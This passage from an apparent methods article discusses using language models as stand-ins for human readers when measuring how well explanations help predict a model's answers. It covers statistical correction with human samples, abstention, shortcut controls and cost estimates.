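With these scores, the full correction is more precise than the human readings alone only if the model and people differ on fewer than about 16% of items. GPT-4 may have differed from people more often than that. Its kappa of 0.486 on StrategyQA would mean it differed from a person on about 26% of items, if both predicted "yes" half the time and never abstained.

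The method also requires that both sets of items be random samples from the same source and that the model be independent of the data used for the correction. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states these conditions for simulated survey respondents. A researcher who adjusts the prompt until the model matches people on the 200 shared items breaks the second condition and needs a fresh sample.

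Each explanation method also needs its own correction, because a model may overestimate one method more than another. Researchers can estimate explanation gain by applying the same formula to the difference between each reader's scores with and without the explanation.

### When people and the model abstain on different items

The illustration assumes that everyone makes a prediction on every item. If people and the model abstain on different items, the difference between their precision scores reflects differences in both accuracy and coverage.

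One solution is to correct the share of items attempted and the share both attempted and predicted correctly, then divide the second by the first. Suppose the model attempts 90% of the items in both samples, and correctly predicts 81% of all items in the large sample and 79% in the small one. People attempt 70% of the items in the small sample and correctly predict 56% of all items in it. The corrected share attempted is $0.90 - (0.90 - 0.70) = 0.70$, and the corrected share predicted correctly is $0.81 - (0.79 - 0.56) = 0.58$. The corrected precision is $0.58 / 0.70$, or about 0.83. Publishing both shares would also show that the model treats many more items as predictable than people do.

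### Controls for shortcuts

A model can match people's scores without using the explanation as they do. The following controls help to detect this.

| Control | Shortcut it can detect | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the explanation | Predicting from prior knowledge or from the explained model's first answer | Accuracy hardly falls |
| Substitute the explanation of another item | Benefiting from general information, or becoming more willing to predict after reading any explanation | The wrong explanation helps about as much as the right one |
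| Add a leakage baseline, which gives away labels but no reasons | Working out what hidden labels mean | Real explanations do no better than the baseline |
| Include more items on which the explained model errs | Giving the right answer instead of the explained model's answer | Accuracy is much lower on these items |
| Use simulators from several families | Resemblance to the explained model | A simulator does unusually well on its own relatives |
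| Use tasks that prior knowledge can't solve | Solving the task directly | The explanation helps only on these tasks |

Poché and colleagues recommend most of these controls, including a leakage baseline such as their classes-as-concepts. The control in the table that substitutes another item's explanation checks whether an explanation contains information specific to its item. Mayne and colleagues instead kept the item the same and took the explanation from another model, which checks whether an explanation contains information specific to the explained model.

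Researchers should publish the no-explanation accuracy as well as the gain, because training can change it. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), training a model to behave as its explanations described raised a predictor's no-explanation accuracy from 73.0% to 78.5%. The model had become easier to predict, so less of the predictor's accuracy was attributed to the explanations. Someone who saw only the normalised gain could wrongly conclude that the explanations had become less informative.

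If a sample includes extra errors by the explained model, a simulator's accuracy on it doesn't estimate its accuracy on ordinary questions. Researchers can calculate both if they record the simulator's accuracy separately for the explained model's correct answers and its errors. For example, a simulator that predicts 95% of the correct answers and 30% of the errors scores 62.5% on a sample split evenly between the two, and 88.5% on ordinary questions if the explained model errs on 10% of them.

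Mills and colleagues give a good reason to choose questions without objective answers. If the explained model usually answers calculus questions correctly, a calculus lesson could help a reader predict its answers, even if the lesson's author knew nothing about the model. The lesson could help people as well as model simulators, so researchers would learn more by running the controls with both. If the wrong explanation helps people as much as it helps model simulators, the problem is probably the task and not the choice of simulator.

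Researchers can also run Chen and colleagues' forced-explanation control with both human and model simulators, to see whether it misleads the model as much as it misleads people.

### Can researchers make a model predict more like a person?

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that weaker models, with their more limited knowledge, are closer to ordinary readers. GPT-4 agreed with people much more than GPT-3.5 did in Chen and colleagues' study, while GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with them slightly more than GPT-4.1 did in Hong and Roth's.

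Results on other annotation tasks are mixed too. In Omar and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, compared with 2 of 12 for the small Llama 3.2 3B. On a dataset about persuasion, replacing a person with Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced agreement from 0.31 to 0.06, while a much smaller Gemma model reduced it only to 0.18, though neither model passed. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini won against more annotators than GPT-4o when rating the quality of prompts. Weaker models may therefore be closer to people on some tasks, but researchers would need human data to find out which tasks.

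Changing the prompt has had limited success. Calderon and colleagues improved nearly all their models by adding four examples of the majority's answers, partly because the examples showed how often people gave each rating. Omar and colleagues found no overall benefit from examples. Models passed in 37% of combinations with a plain prompt, 35% with examples, 35% with step-by-step reasoning, and 41% with a majority vote over all three. Automatic prompt optimisation didn't help the open models either. Picking the best prompt for each combination raised the pass rate to 47%, but some of that increase may come from giving each model several chances to pass.

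Neither study tested a prompt telling the model to reason like a layperson. Such a prompt might make a model abstain when an explanation leaves out an obscure fact, but it might also make the model imitate a stereotype of an uninformed reader. In Poché and colleagues' study, telling Qwen to imitate a classifier generally lowered its score, so asking a model to imitate something does not necessarily make it better at doing so. To test a layperson prompt, researchers could compare the model's predictions with people's, both on items that depend on obscure facts and on items that don't.

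They should judge any such change by agreement on individual items, not just by whether the model's accuracy falls to the human level. Suppose a model is right on 90% of yes/no items, people are right on 80%, and the two agree on 80%. Reversing one in eight of the model's predictions at random would lower its accuracy to people's 80%, but it would also lower its agreement with them to 72.5%.

### How much human work can a model save?

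Chen and colleagues paid 60 cents per judgement. At that rate, a check with 200 items, three people per item and two conditions would cost 720 dollars, excluding training. The correction needs only one person per item, so researchers who mainly want an accurate average should spend their money on more items rather than more readers per item.

Human studies become expensive when the difference between two explanation methods is small. If people are right about 80% of the time and read different items for each method, researchers would need roughly 1,000 human readings per method for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. That would cost about $1,200 per comparison. Developers who want to try hundreds of settings can't run such a study for each one, and Mills and colleagues point out that relying on people alone rules out automatic tuning. They also mention a project that explained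 every neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL, which produced far too many explanations for people to evaluate.

A model can reduce the number of human readings needed, but only to the extent that it succeeds and fails on the same items as people. If $r$ is the correlation between the model's and people's scores on individual items, even unlimited model readings can reduce the number of human readings by at most a fraction $r^2$. In the illustration where scores differ on 20% of items, $r$ is about 0.28, so the largest possible reduction is 8%. Where they differ on 10%, $r$ is about 0.66 and the largest possible reduction is 44%, which would lower the 1,000 readings per method to about 560.

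Without human readings, a larger sample only narrows the interval around the model's own score. On the 2,000 items in the illustration, the model alone gives 0.90 ± 0.013. With 200,000 items, the interval would shrink to about ±0.001 but stay centred near 0.90. The best estimates of human precision are between 0.80 and 0.82.
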